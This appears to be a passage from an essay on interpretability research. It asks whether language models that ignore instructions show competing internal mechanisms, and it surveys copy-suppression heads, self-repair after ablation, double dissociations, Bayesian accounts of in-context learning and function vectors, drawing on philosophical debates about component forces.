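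### A robot that picks up the wrong object

The most explicit test of a competition hypothesis comes from robotics. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied world action models, which predict future video together with a robot's movements. In simulated scenes with two candidate objects, the model OpenWAM nearly always handled the one it had learned to handle in training, even when the instruction named the other.

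OpenWAM generates movements by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action over several steps, so it has no next-token distribution. A close counterpart to the single-distribution view is that the model has learned one distribution over actions, given the scene and the instruction.

Ji and colleagues propose that the network attaches a "prior tag" to the object favoured by training and an "instruction tag" to the object named in the instruction, and that the stronger tag determines the action. Call the named object A and the habitual one B. To estimate the tags, they subtracted the representation of B from that of A under each of two instructions, using the same image. They then calculated

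I = (difference when told A − difference when told B) / 2

U = (difference when told A + difference when told B) / 2

In this example, single numbers stand in for the real differences, which are long vectors. If the difference is −6 when the instruction names A and −10 when it names B, then I is 2 and U is −8. Naming A shifts the balance towards A, but B stays ahead in both cases.

Adding 32 times I to the representation of A raised the success rate from 3.8% (5 of 132 scenes) to 53.0% (70 of 132). Shifting the component associated with the prior from B to A also raised it, to 50.8%. The network therefore contained usable information about the instruction, even though the robot did not follow it.

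The evidence for a separate prior tag is weaker. Because U stays the same when the instruction changes, it contains every visual difference between the objects and any preference learned in training. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Shifting U towards A might make A look more like B to the later layers. The robot would then still reach for whatever resembled its usual target, with no competition between a prior and an instruction.

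Both interventions also used the true outline of each object, so the researchers were showing the network where the target was. Multiplying I by 32 may produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use.

The failure is easy to explain without competing tags. If the scene nearly always determined the task during training, the instruction added almost no information, so the model could have learned to predict actions while giving the instruction little weight.

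## Do opposing contributions to a token's score amount to competition?

When a ban on a word failed in Rana's experiments, the last feed-forward layer raised the word's score while the last attention layer lowered it. Such findings rely on a logit being a sum, so what they mean depends on what positive and negative terms in a sum can show.

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital. "London" is the context answer and "Paris" the memory answer. In this invented example, three sets of components contribute to the two logits:

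| Component | "London" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Context heads | +4 | 0 |
| Memory components | 0 | +3 |
| Suppressing head | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3 |

"London" is 0.5 behind. If no other token has a noticeable probability, softmax gives it about 38%. Without the suppressing head, it would be 1 ahead and get about 73%, so the head changes which city the model names under greedy decoding. This is clearly component conflict, but it also occurs when nothing has gone wrong.

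### Opposing pushes in ordinary recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes true statements such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others attend to "country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject. A third type does both, and the feed-forward layers also promote countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because all of these mechanisms promote it, although most of them could not find the answer alone.

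The heads that read the subject promote much the same words whatever the question. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball" relative to "USA", while the heads that read "country of" do the opposite. "Basketball" ends up with a lower score because few other components promote it. This is component conflict by the definition used here, even though the model is only recalling a fact.

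Chughtai and colleagues also give a toy example in which a network decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias of 1.5 favours "false". For 6, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "true". For 4, it is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer is "false". The bias opposes both circuits on every number, but it doesn't compete with them, because without it the network would wrongly answer "true" for 4.

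### Which side is a head on?

As with the heads in GPT-2 small, lowering the context answer shifts the odds between the two answers just as raising the memory answer would. The effects on other tokens differ. Add "Rome" to the example, with a logit of 2:

| Action of the head | London | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 1.5 from "London" | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| Adds 1.5 to "Paris" | 36% | 59% | 5% |

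Measured on "Paris" against "Rome", the suppressing head has no effect at all, so it supports the memory answer only against "London".

The choice of comparison can also hide part of a task. In an earlier study, a model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the researchers measured the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Chughtai and colleagues point out that this difference captures how the model selects between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next. A component that raises both scores equally contributes zero to the difference. They instead compared each token's score with the average over the vocabulary, which reveals such components, but the average is also a choice of reference point.

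Averaging over many prompts can also hide a head's effect. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, sorted false-statement prompts by the kind of answer they required, such as a place, a language or an organisation. In Pythia-6.9b, two heads favoured the context answer for some kinds and the memory answer for others. Their average effects on the logit difference between the two answers were 0.00 and 0.03, so a researcher who looked only at the whole set could dismiss them as irrelevant. One head's effect had a standard deviation of 0.78 across individual prompts.

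### The final rescaling

Just before the output, the network divides the final vector by a measure of its size, which rescales every contribution at once. If a late component added a large vector unrelated to either city and doubled that measure, the contributions in the first example would shrink from 4, 3 and −1.5 to 2, 1.5 and −0.75. "London" would then be only 0.25 behind, and its probability would rise from 38% to 44%, although the added vector contributed directly to neither city's score.

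The rescaling often has only a modest effect. Chughtai and colleagues cite it as one reason the same head's measured contribution varies a little between prompts. It makes each contribution depend on all the others, but it scales them all equally, so it cannot change which token scores highest. Softmax also links the tokens, since raising one token's probability lowers the others, but this is true of any prediction, including one about a coin toss.

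### Evidence for and against

Adding positive and negative numbers is also how a single reasoner should combine evidence. Bayes' rule takes a simple form when it uses the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + weight of clue 1 + weight of clue 2 + …

A clue's weight is the logarithm of how many times more likely the clue is if one answer is right than if the other is. The weights can be added as long as the clues are independent of each other, given the answer.

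A person guessing the next word of the prompt about France might start, from general knowledge, with odds of about 1 to 20 for "London", a log-odds of −3. The false sentence is strong evidence that "London" will appear again, and multiplies the odds by about 55 (+4). But perhaps writers seldom repeat a sentence word for word, which divides the odds by about 4.5 (−1.5). The log-odds sum to −0.5, so the person gives "London" a probability of 38%.

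These are the numbers from the table of heads, but here they describe one person weighing three considerations. We would describe that person as uncertain rather than as three rivals fighting over the answer. Opposite signs in a transformer therefore fit the single-distribution view as well as the competition view. They also don't show that the heads carry evidence in this sense. Chughtai and colleagues only speculate that it is easier for models to combine evidence from several simple circuits than to solve a task in one long chain of steps.

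*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example that looks like this kind of weighing. The researchers traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using features in a simplified replacement network, and then tested the results on the original model. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The features for these findings activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, with pregnancy and blood pressure contributing most. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active.

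The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis. The model represented two incompatible diagnoses and one determined its suggestion, but a doctor who considers both is not in conflict in any interesting sense.

### Are the separate contributions real?

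Philosophers of physics disagree about whether the parts of a similar sum are real. Gravity pulls two charged particles together, while the electric force may push them apart. Physicists add these two component forces to get the total, or resultant, which determines the acceleration. Cartwright argues in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1980) that only the resultant exists. In her view, people add forces when they calculate, but the components are "there" only metaphorically.

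John Stuart Mill held that when causes combine in this way, one never "defeats or frustrates another", because each has its full effect. A body pushed north and east travels as far north and as far east as each force alone would have carried it. Cartwright objects that a body pulled left and right by equal forces stays where it is, yet on Mill's account it has moved several feet both ways.

Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, also rejects component forces but finds a gap in this reasoning. The tug to left and right shows at most that the *effects* of the forces are not parts of the total effect. The forces themselves could still be parts of the total force. Wilson objects instead that the resultant is enough to cause the motion. If the components also existed, they would be enough too, so every such motion would have two complete causes. Wilson adds that someone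 slowly losing a tug of war feels a single pull, with the size and direction of the resultant.

Massin (2017) argues in *The Composition of Forces* that component and resultant forces both exist. In this view, the resultant is what remains of the components once the opposing parts have cancelled. Each force can either accelerate a body or prevent an opposing force from doing so. Suppose Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff while Juliet pulls him back less strongly. The part of Tybalt's push that Juliet failed to cancel moves Romeo, so Tybalt alone is responsible for the fall. Massin argues that accounts which deny either kind of force cannot explain why Tybalt is to blame and Juliet isn't.

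Cartwright's objection is hard to apply to a transformer, because the network actually performs the addition. Each head produces a vector, and the network adds it to the residual stream. A researcher can save that vector, double it or delete it. Dethier (2019), in *Forces in a true and physical sense*, argues that the real forces are those that represent particular physical interactions, such as a collision or a gravitational attraction, and that the total force only encodes their combined effect. The heads' vectors meet a similar standard, since each comes from an identifiable operation.

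The figures of 4, 3 and −1.5 are less secure. The network compares only the final vector with the output vectors, so it never calculates how much each head added to "London"; the researcher does. Researchers can also divide the sum in more than one way. Chughtai and colleagues split each head's output according to the word it came from, and found that some heads combine two separate contributions. If a head adds 3 to a token's score by attending to one word and subtracts 1 by attending to another, a researcher could report one contribution of +2 or two opposing ones. Whether there is component conflict then depends on how the researcher divides the sum.

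Massin's account is the most favourable to the competition view because it holds that opposing forces really prevent each other's effects, but it does not identify a single winner in the example. The memory components and the suppressing head together push towards "Paris" by 4.5, against 4 for "London", and the remaining 0.5 belongs to them jointly. Removing the suppressing head would raise "London" to 73%, and removing the memory components would raise it to 92%.

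Prevention does not imply process conflict either. In Massin's simplest case, an apple hangs from a branch, and the branch and the Earth's gravity each prevent the other from moving it, though neither computes an answer. If the contributions are real, then component conflict is real, but the stronger senses of conflict still need separate evidence.

Mill's remark still suggests a test. In a pure sum, the context heads add 4 to the score for "London" and the suppressing head subtracts 1.5, but neither changes the other's contribution. If one component's output changes what another contributes, the network is doing more than adding.

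### A head that reacts to other heads

*Competition of Mechanisms* found two heads in GPT-2 small that oppose the context answer. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had already examined one of them, in layer 10, on ordinary web text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for "love" as the next word, which makes the correct word, "war", more probable.

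They first looked for this behaviour in the head's weights. For about 96% of the vocabulary, when they fed the head a signal that a word was likely to come next, it attended most strongly to that same word. For about 85%, when the head attended to a word, that word was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's full effect on the model's output distribution.

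The suppression depends on what other heads have written. McDougall and colleagues showed this using sentences in which, for example, John and Mary visit a shop and Mary hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". Three heads in layer 9 copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated those three heads, the suppressing heads attended less to "John" and lowered its score less. This is one way a network can compensate for damage.

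In the example about France, a head with a fixed output would still subtract 1.5 from the score of "London" if the context heads stopped promoting it. A copy-suppressing head would subtract little or nothing, because there would be no prediction to suppress. A single table of contributions cannot distinguish these two heads. Distinguishing them requires intervening on one component, here the context heads, and measuring the other.

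Within a single pass, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, because each layer finishes before the next begins. The copying heads therefore cannot respond to heads in later layers, and two heads cannot take turns inhibiting each other until one is suppressed.

Copy suppression also improves the model's predictions on average. McDougall and colleagues found that the layer-10 head makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. They suggest this only as a possible reason why such heads form. If they are right, the head would be correcting overconfidence within a single prediction, which is compatible with the single-distribution view, though a head that promoted a different answer would be harder to reconcile with it.

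### False statements, or any copied word?

Campregher and colleagues tested whether the suppressing heads target false statements in particular. The heads might lower the scores of words that the model treats as wrong, or of any word that it is about to copy. Under either hypothesis, strengthening the heads should produce more answers from the model's memory when the prompt contains a false statement.

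The researchers therefore replaced the false statement with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads made correct answers steadily less common, though it should have had little effect if the heads targeted falsehoods. When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the copied word by ten, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9b each gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia's wrong answers were usually "the" or "also", which are not competing facts.

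General copy suppression is a better explanation than general damage to the models, which a change as drastic as multiplying attention by ten might have caused. In the original false-statement prompts, strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by up to ten times mostly left the answers unchanged.

A further comparison supports this. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model could copy the memory answer from the subject's name. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the memory answer to 71% of these prompts. For the other prompts, it gave the memory answer to 23% and neither answer to 45%. Pythia-6.9b showed more sign of real recall, since strengthening its heads raised memory answers from about 30% to about 40% even when the subject's name contained no hint.

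These heads therefore interact with the copying heads without representing memory. They favour the memory answer only when the prompt contains a false answer. If the prompt states the truth, the same mechanism works against the fact the model learned.

### Outvoted or inhibited

Claude 3.5 Haiku shows both addition and interaction in closely related prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is invented or at least obscure, and the model apologised that it could find no record of such a person. Sport-related features promoted the name of a sport, but a parallel pathway promoting "I apologize" had more influence. Lindsey and colleagues say the sports pathway was "outvoted", which describes addition.

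The apology came from a set of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers weakened or turned off the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". In this case the network had largely switched off the features that would have promoted the apology, rather than outweighing their contribution to its score.

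Interventions support this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the known-entity feature "competing". This competition is unusual because the feature represents that the name is familiar, not which sport the person plays. The same circuit helps explain some false answers. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the model eventually declined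 to answer. This internal evidence suggests that a mistaken signal of familiarity had weakened the model's caution, although someone who saw only the answer might have said that an urge to answer had overpowered it.

The account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The tracing method also treats attention as fixed, so it cannot show one component changing where another attends, which is how copy suppression works.

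### Sorting the cases

The table applies Mill's test to these results and to some earlier ones.

| Case | Does one part change what another contributes? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of true facts in Pythia-2.8b | Very little: heads that read "country of" hardly depend on the subject | Mostly summation |
| Sport against apology, unknown name | Not as far as the researchers could trace | Summation |
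| Copying and suppressing heads in GPT-2 small | Yes, suppression weakens when copying stops | Interaction |
| Known names and "can't answer" features | Yes, one set inhibits the other | Interaction |
| Refusal features and answer selection (Goel and colleagues) | Yes, refusal features change where heads attend | Interaction |
| Context and memory heads in Pythia-1.4b (Yu and colleagues) | Not tested | At least summation |
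| Last layer in failed bans (Rana) | Not tested | At least summation |

In each of the three interactions, one part of the model adjusts how strongly another affects the output. None of them amounts to a process conflict between a context answer and a memory answer. The suppressing heads supply no alternative word, the known-name features do not name a sport, and the refusal features do not pick the wrong option. The known-name circuit comes closest, because it helps determine which of two incompatible responses the model gives.

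Rana's result could also be an interaction. The last feed-forward layer promoted the banned word less when the ban worked, as one would expect if an earlier component had changed its input. A direct test would remove the last attention layer's output from the feed-forward layer's input but keep it in the final sum. If the feed-forward layer then promoted "Paris" more strongly, the attention layer must have been weakening that promotion as well as subtracting from the word's score directly.

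## Can processes be told apart when the network repairs itself?

Researchers often work out what a component does by removing it, and psychologists have long drawn similar conclusions from brain injuries. If one patient does badly on task X but normally on task Y, and a patient with damage elsewhere shows the reverse, psychologists call the pattern a double dissociation. They usually take it as evidence that the two tasks rely on separate processes.

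One patient who can do one task but not another would not be enough to show that the tasks depend on separate processes. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Walking also needs the knee but puts less strain on it.

Jin and colleagues found that removing memory heads reduced the share of memory answers, and removing context heads reduced the share of context answers. These two shares add up to 100%, so they amount to one measurement. Any two parts that push a single score difference in opposite directions would give the same pattern. The result is therefore not a proper double dissociation, which needs two separate tests, for example questions about well-known facts with no passage, and questions about invented facts whose answers are in a passage.

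The inference also assumes that the undamaged parts work as they did before. Psychologists usually state this as a rule that damage can remove components but cannot add new ones, as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation*. Ablation satisfies this rule because it leaves every other weight in the network unchanged. But later components receive a different input, so their contributions can change. These changes often compensate for part of the lost effect, which researchers call self-repair.

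### A contribution of 3 that costs only 1

Suppose a prompt says that the capital of France is London, but the model still favours "Paris". The invented figures below are contributions to the logit difference ("Paris" minus "London") before and after a researcher ablates a memory head.

| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory head | +3 | 0 |
| Late feed-forward layer | −1.5 | −0.5 |
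| Backup head | +0.2 | +1 |
| Everything else | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Effect of the changed final rescaling | 0 | +0.2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

The head's direct effect is the 3 that it adds itself. Its total effect is the fall in the final score, which is only 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

self-repair = change in final score − change in direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2

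If these are the only two likely answers, the probability of "Paris" falls from 95% to 88%. Without the compensation, it would have fallen to 50%. A researcher who looked only at the ablation result might call the head unimportant, and would rank it below a head that contributes 1.5 and has no backup.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured a real case with similar proportions. They studied heads that copy the right name in sentences like those McDougall and colleagues used, about John and Mary. When they stored the weights of ten such heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the final score fell by only 0.54.

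Backups can also create a double dissociation between tasks that normally use all the same parts. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* gives the example of a person who uses the legs and the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. After injuring the right hand, the person can't write but can pick fruit with the left. After injuring the legs, the person can't pick fruit but can write sitting down.

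Two attention heads might both serve recall and copying. If the network could compensate for losing the first only in copying, and for losing the second only in recall, ablation would make the first look like a memory head and the second like a context head.

### From whole layers to single heads

*The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They used direct logit attribution to calculate each layer's direct effect on the score of the most probable token. To find the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much the token's score changed.

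The researchers expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removal also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In the examples they examined closely, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less after the removal.

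At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation tracked the lost contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit explained 92% of the variance. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, up to a million tokens for each model. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with large direct effects, the head's contribution had no clear relation to how much its removal lowered the right token's score. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and removing a helpful head raised that score.

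Part of the compensation came from the final rescaling rather than from another head or layer. A head that strongly promotes the right token usually pushes the final vector in a similar direction to other components, so removing it tends to make that vector smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but treat the figure as only a rough indication.

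Individual feed-forward units, or neurons, supplied another part of the repair. Like the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, they often subtracted less from a token's score once the head promoting it was removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active one offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

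### Does anything react to the damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. Ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after another is ablated from one that was responding to the same signal all along.

To test intermediate states, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons by degrees from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal was weak enough. For 68 of the 81 later units they tested, the contribution instead followed a sloping line:

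contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the signal

Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The slope was negative in 52 of the 68 units, so they opposed the signal, and opposed it less as it weakened. On this account, the units already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation reduces their opposition by leaving less signal to oppose, without anything reacting to the damage.

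The final rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes the researchers checked, perhaps because replacing one natural value with another doesn't necessarily shrink the final vector. The study covers only one task, and the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common in other tasks or units.

Some backup heads add support for the right answer, rather than only ceasing to subtract from it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small. That name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increased their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit also followed a sloping line. The backups may therefore respond gradually rather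 than switching on, but after the ablation the right name still reaches the output through different heads.

Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the component it backs up is removed. The gap between separate and joint removal can be much larger in other networks. On a sorting task in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), ablating certain components one at a time changed accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while ablating them all at once lowered it by 43.8%.

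Self-repair may be less effective in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, removing a similar amount of direct contribution from each. They then repeated the ablation while holding either the backup heads alone or both the backup and suppressing heads at their outputs from the intact model. The table shows four of the models. A negative number means the ablation increased the right name's lead.

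| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with backups held fixed | Fall with backups and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two smallest models more than made up for the loss, while in the largest, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 from the right name's lead in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so Pythia-12B has less suppression to release.

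The largest model still has backups, since the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88 when the researchers held them fixed. But it took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in that model, compared with one in Pythia-1B. Backups may therefore be harder to identify in larger models, even if they restore less of the output. These results come from a single task.

### Dissociations without separate modules

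Even without self-repair, a double dissociation does not guarantee separate processes. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a neural network that pronounced words through their meanings. The network had no separate components for concrete and abstract words, yet damage could impair either kind more than the other.

*Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the feedback connections that helped the network settle on a meaning. Abstract words depended more on the connections from spelling to meaning. Both kinds of words used both sets of connections, but damaging the feedback connections therefore tended to impair concrete words more, and damaging the connections from spelling tended to impair abstract words more.

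Random damage to a single set of connections could also produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues confirmed this in 100 copies of a simpler network by cutting between 10% and 80% of the connections from spelling to meaning. Most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes similar results in another network to chance, because when many copies are damaged, a few will fall at each end of a bell curve.

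Chance is less of a problem in language models, because researchers can average over thousands of prompts. Chance matters more when they search hundreds of heads for the few with the most selective effects, unless they test those heads on new prompts. Averaging would not remove systematic differences in how two tasks use shared parts, such as those in Plaut's network.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation and proposed a stricter test, the reversed association. Suppose recall and copying both depend on one process, and each either always improves or always worsens as that process becomes more efficient. Then the two scores must always move together or always move in opposite directions. If one intervention raises both from 50% to 70%, and another then raises copying to 90% but lowers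 recall to 60%, a single process of this kind cannot explain the results.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, show that a reversed association doesn't establish that the two processes are independent, because the efficiency of one might determine the efficiency of the other. Overcompensation isn't a problem for the test, because the test doesn't assume that an ablation helps a process or that it harms one. But the test does assume that strengthening a process always moves performance on a given task in the same direction. That assumption might fail in a language model, where strengthening a process could improve the answers up to a point and then make them worse.

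Davies defends double dissociations as evidence for the best available explanation, not as proof. This seems right for language models too, but self-repair and shared components are plausible rival explanations. Double dissociations can also fail to reveal modules that do exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that this failure is typical.

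### Can a process outlast its parts?

A defender of the competition view can reply that self-repair is evidence only against equating a process with a fixed set of attention heads. They can instead define a process as a pattern of computation that different parts of the network can carry out, just as a shop can stay open when one employee covers for another.

Some evidence supports this. Gong and colleagues found sets of three other heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the main name-copying heads. Removing those sets did not make the backup heads stand out as newly important, so the backups' response depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much the output was disturbed. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and that they begin to do so when given the main heads' usual input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*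 (2026) similarly reports structurally different circuits that carry out the same function.

But the reply applies to only part of self-repair, because rescaling and released suppression do not compute the answer by another route. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 of the lost lead. Of this, 0.51 came from a net increase in the other components' contributions, 0.32 from released suppression, and most of the rest from rescaling.

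The reply also doesn't establish how many processes there are, since a single computation with backup components would show the same redundancy. If any component can take over for another, defenders of the reply need to say what evidence would show that a process is absent.

None of these experiments involved an overridden instruction. The prompts in *The Hydra Effect* contained no false statement, and the sentences about names had no memorised answer. Jin and colleagues tested prompts that had both a memorised answer and a different one in the context. After they removed the context heads as a group, the models rarely gave the answer from the context, so any backups for copying restored little of the lost behaviour.

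### Interventions that self-repair distorts less

Researchers can reduce the problem by ablating suspected backups together with the main component. They can also hold later components at their intact outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, to measure how much of the loss those components were offsetting. But this combines activations that would never normally occur together, and in Pythia-12B the score fell by more than the researchers had removed.

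Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding replacement with zeros, which changes the size of the final vector most, or holding the final rescaling fixed. They also suggest path patching, which confines the change to one route through the network. The choice of replacement can determine the result. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), replacing neurons' outputs with zeros led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing the outputs with values from other inputs.

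Changing a component's output may be a better way to count processes than deleting the component. A researcher could replace a memory head's output for France with its output for Italy, so that it promotes "Rome" instead of "Paris". Because an answer is still present, a backup that responds to a missing answer should stay inactive. If the model then answered "Rome" whenever it used memory, but still gave the same answers from the context, this would be better evidence of a separate recall process than a drop in accuracy after ablation. Interchange interventions use this kind of swap. A counterweight could still complicate the results, since it might oppose "Rome" as strongly as it normally opposes "Paris".

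## Could the model simply have inferred a different task?

A model that overrides an instruction may have inferred a different task from the one the user set and carried it out normally. This is the main alternative to the two-process explanation, which assumes that the model inferred the user's task and that something then interfered. Suppose a prompt contains the phrase "Spill the ___" and a rule against using the word "beans". If the model treats the prompt only as a phrase to complete, "beans" is the correct answer.

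### The prompt as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, after the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true.

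Their explanation starts from pretraining. A document usually keeps to one theme or format, such as a short biography, and a model that works out which one will predict the rest of the document better. The same ability works on prompts. The model's prediction is then an average over possible tasks, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

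By Bayes' rule, P(task | prompt) is proportional to how common the task is, multiplied by how likely the prompt would be if that were the task. Here is an invented case with only two possible tasks:

| | Complete the phrase | Obey the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 9 | 1 |
| Relative likelihood of the instruction | 1 | 30 |
| Product | 9 | 30 |
| Probability of the task | 23% | 77% |

If completing the phrase always gives "beans" and obeying the ban never does, the model gives "beans" a probability of 23%. For a more familiar phrase, with prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of completing it, the probability after the same instruction would be 77%. In both cases the instruction shifts the odds toward obeying by a factor of 30, and no part of the calculation counteracts it. The factor is 30 rather than a million because people also quote bans, joke about them and forget them.

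Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the most probable answer becomes the right one for the task, provided that each example distinguishes the task from its rivals by more than the error introduced by the prompt's odd format. The format is odd because a real biography never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof offers no such guarantee for a single ban. It also assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. Like McCoy and colleagues' analysis of ciphers, it describes what an ideal predictor would output, not how a network computes it.

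### Vectors that carry a task

In 2023, two groups found internal states that do seem to represent tasks. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted theirs in four steps:

1. They gave a model prompts with examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each attention head's output at the last position.
2. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer followed a rule, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
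3. They picked the heads with the largest effect across many tasks (ten heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters) and added up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.
4. They added the vector to the residual stream, about a third of the way through the network, on a prompt with no examples.

Across six tasks, the vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures include only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence about a word ended with "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the opposite word 53% of the time with the antonym vector and 2% without it. In effect, the researchers produced an override by changing the task state without changing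 the text.

Todd and colleagues found that the vectors had little effect when added in late layers. A vector that only raised the scores of certain answers should work there too, so they infer that the vectors trigger computations in the layers that follow.

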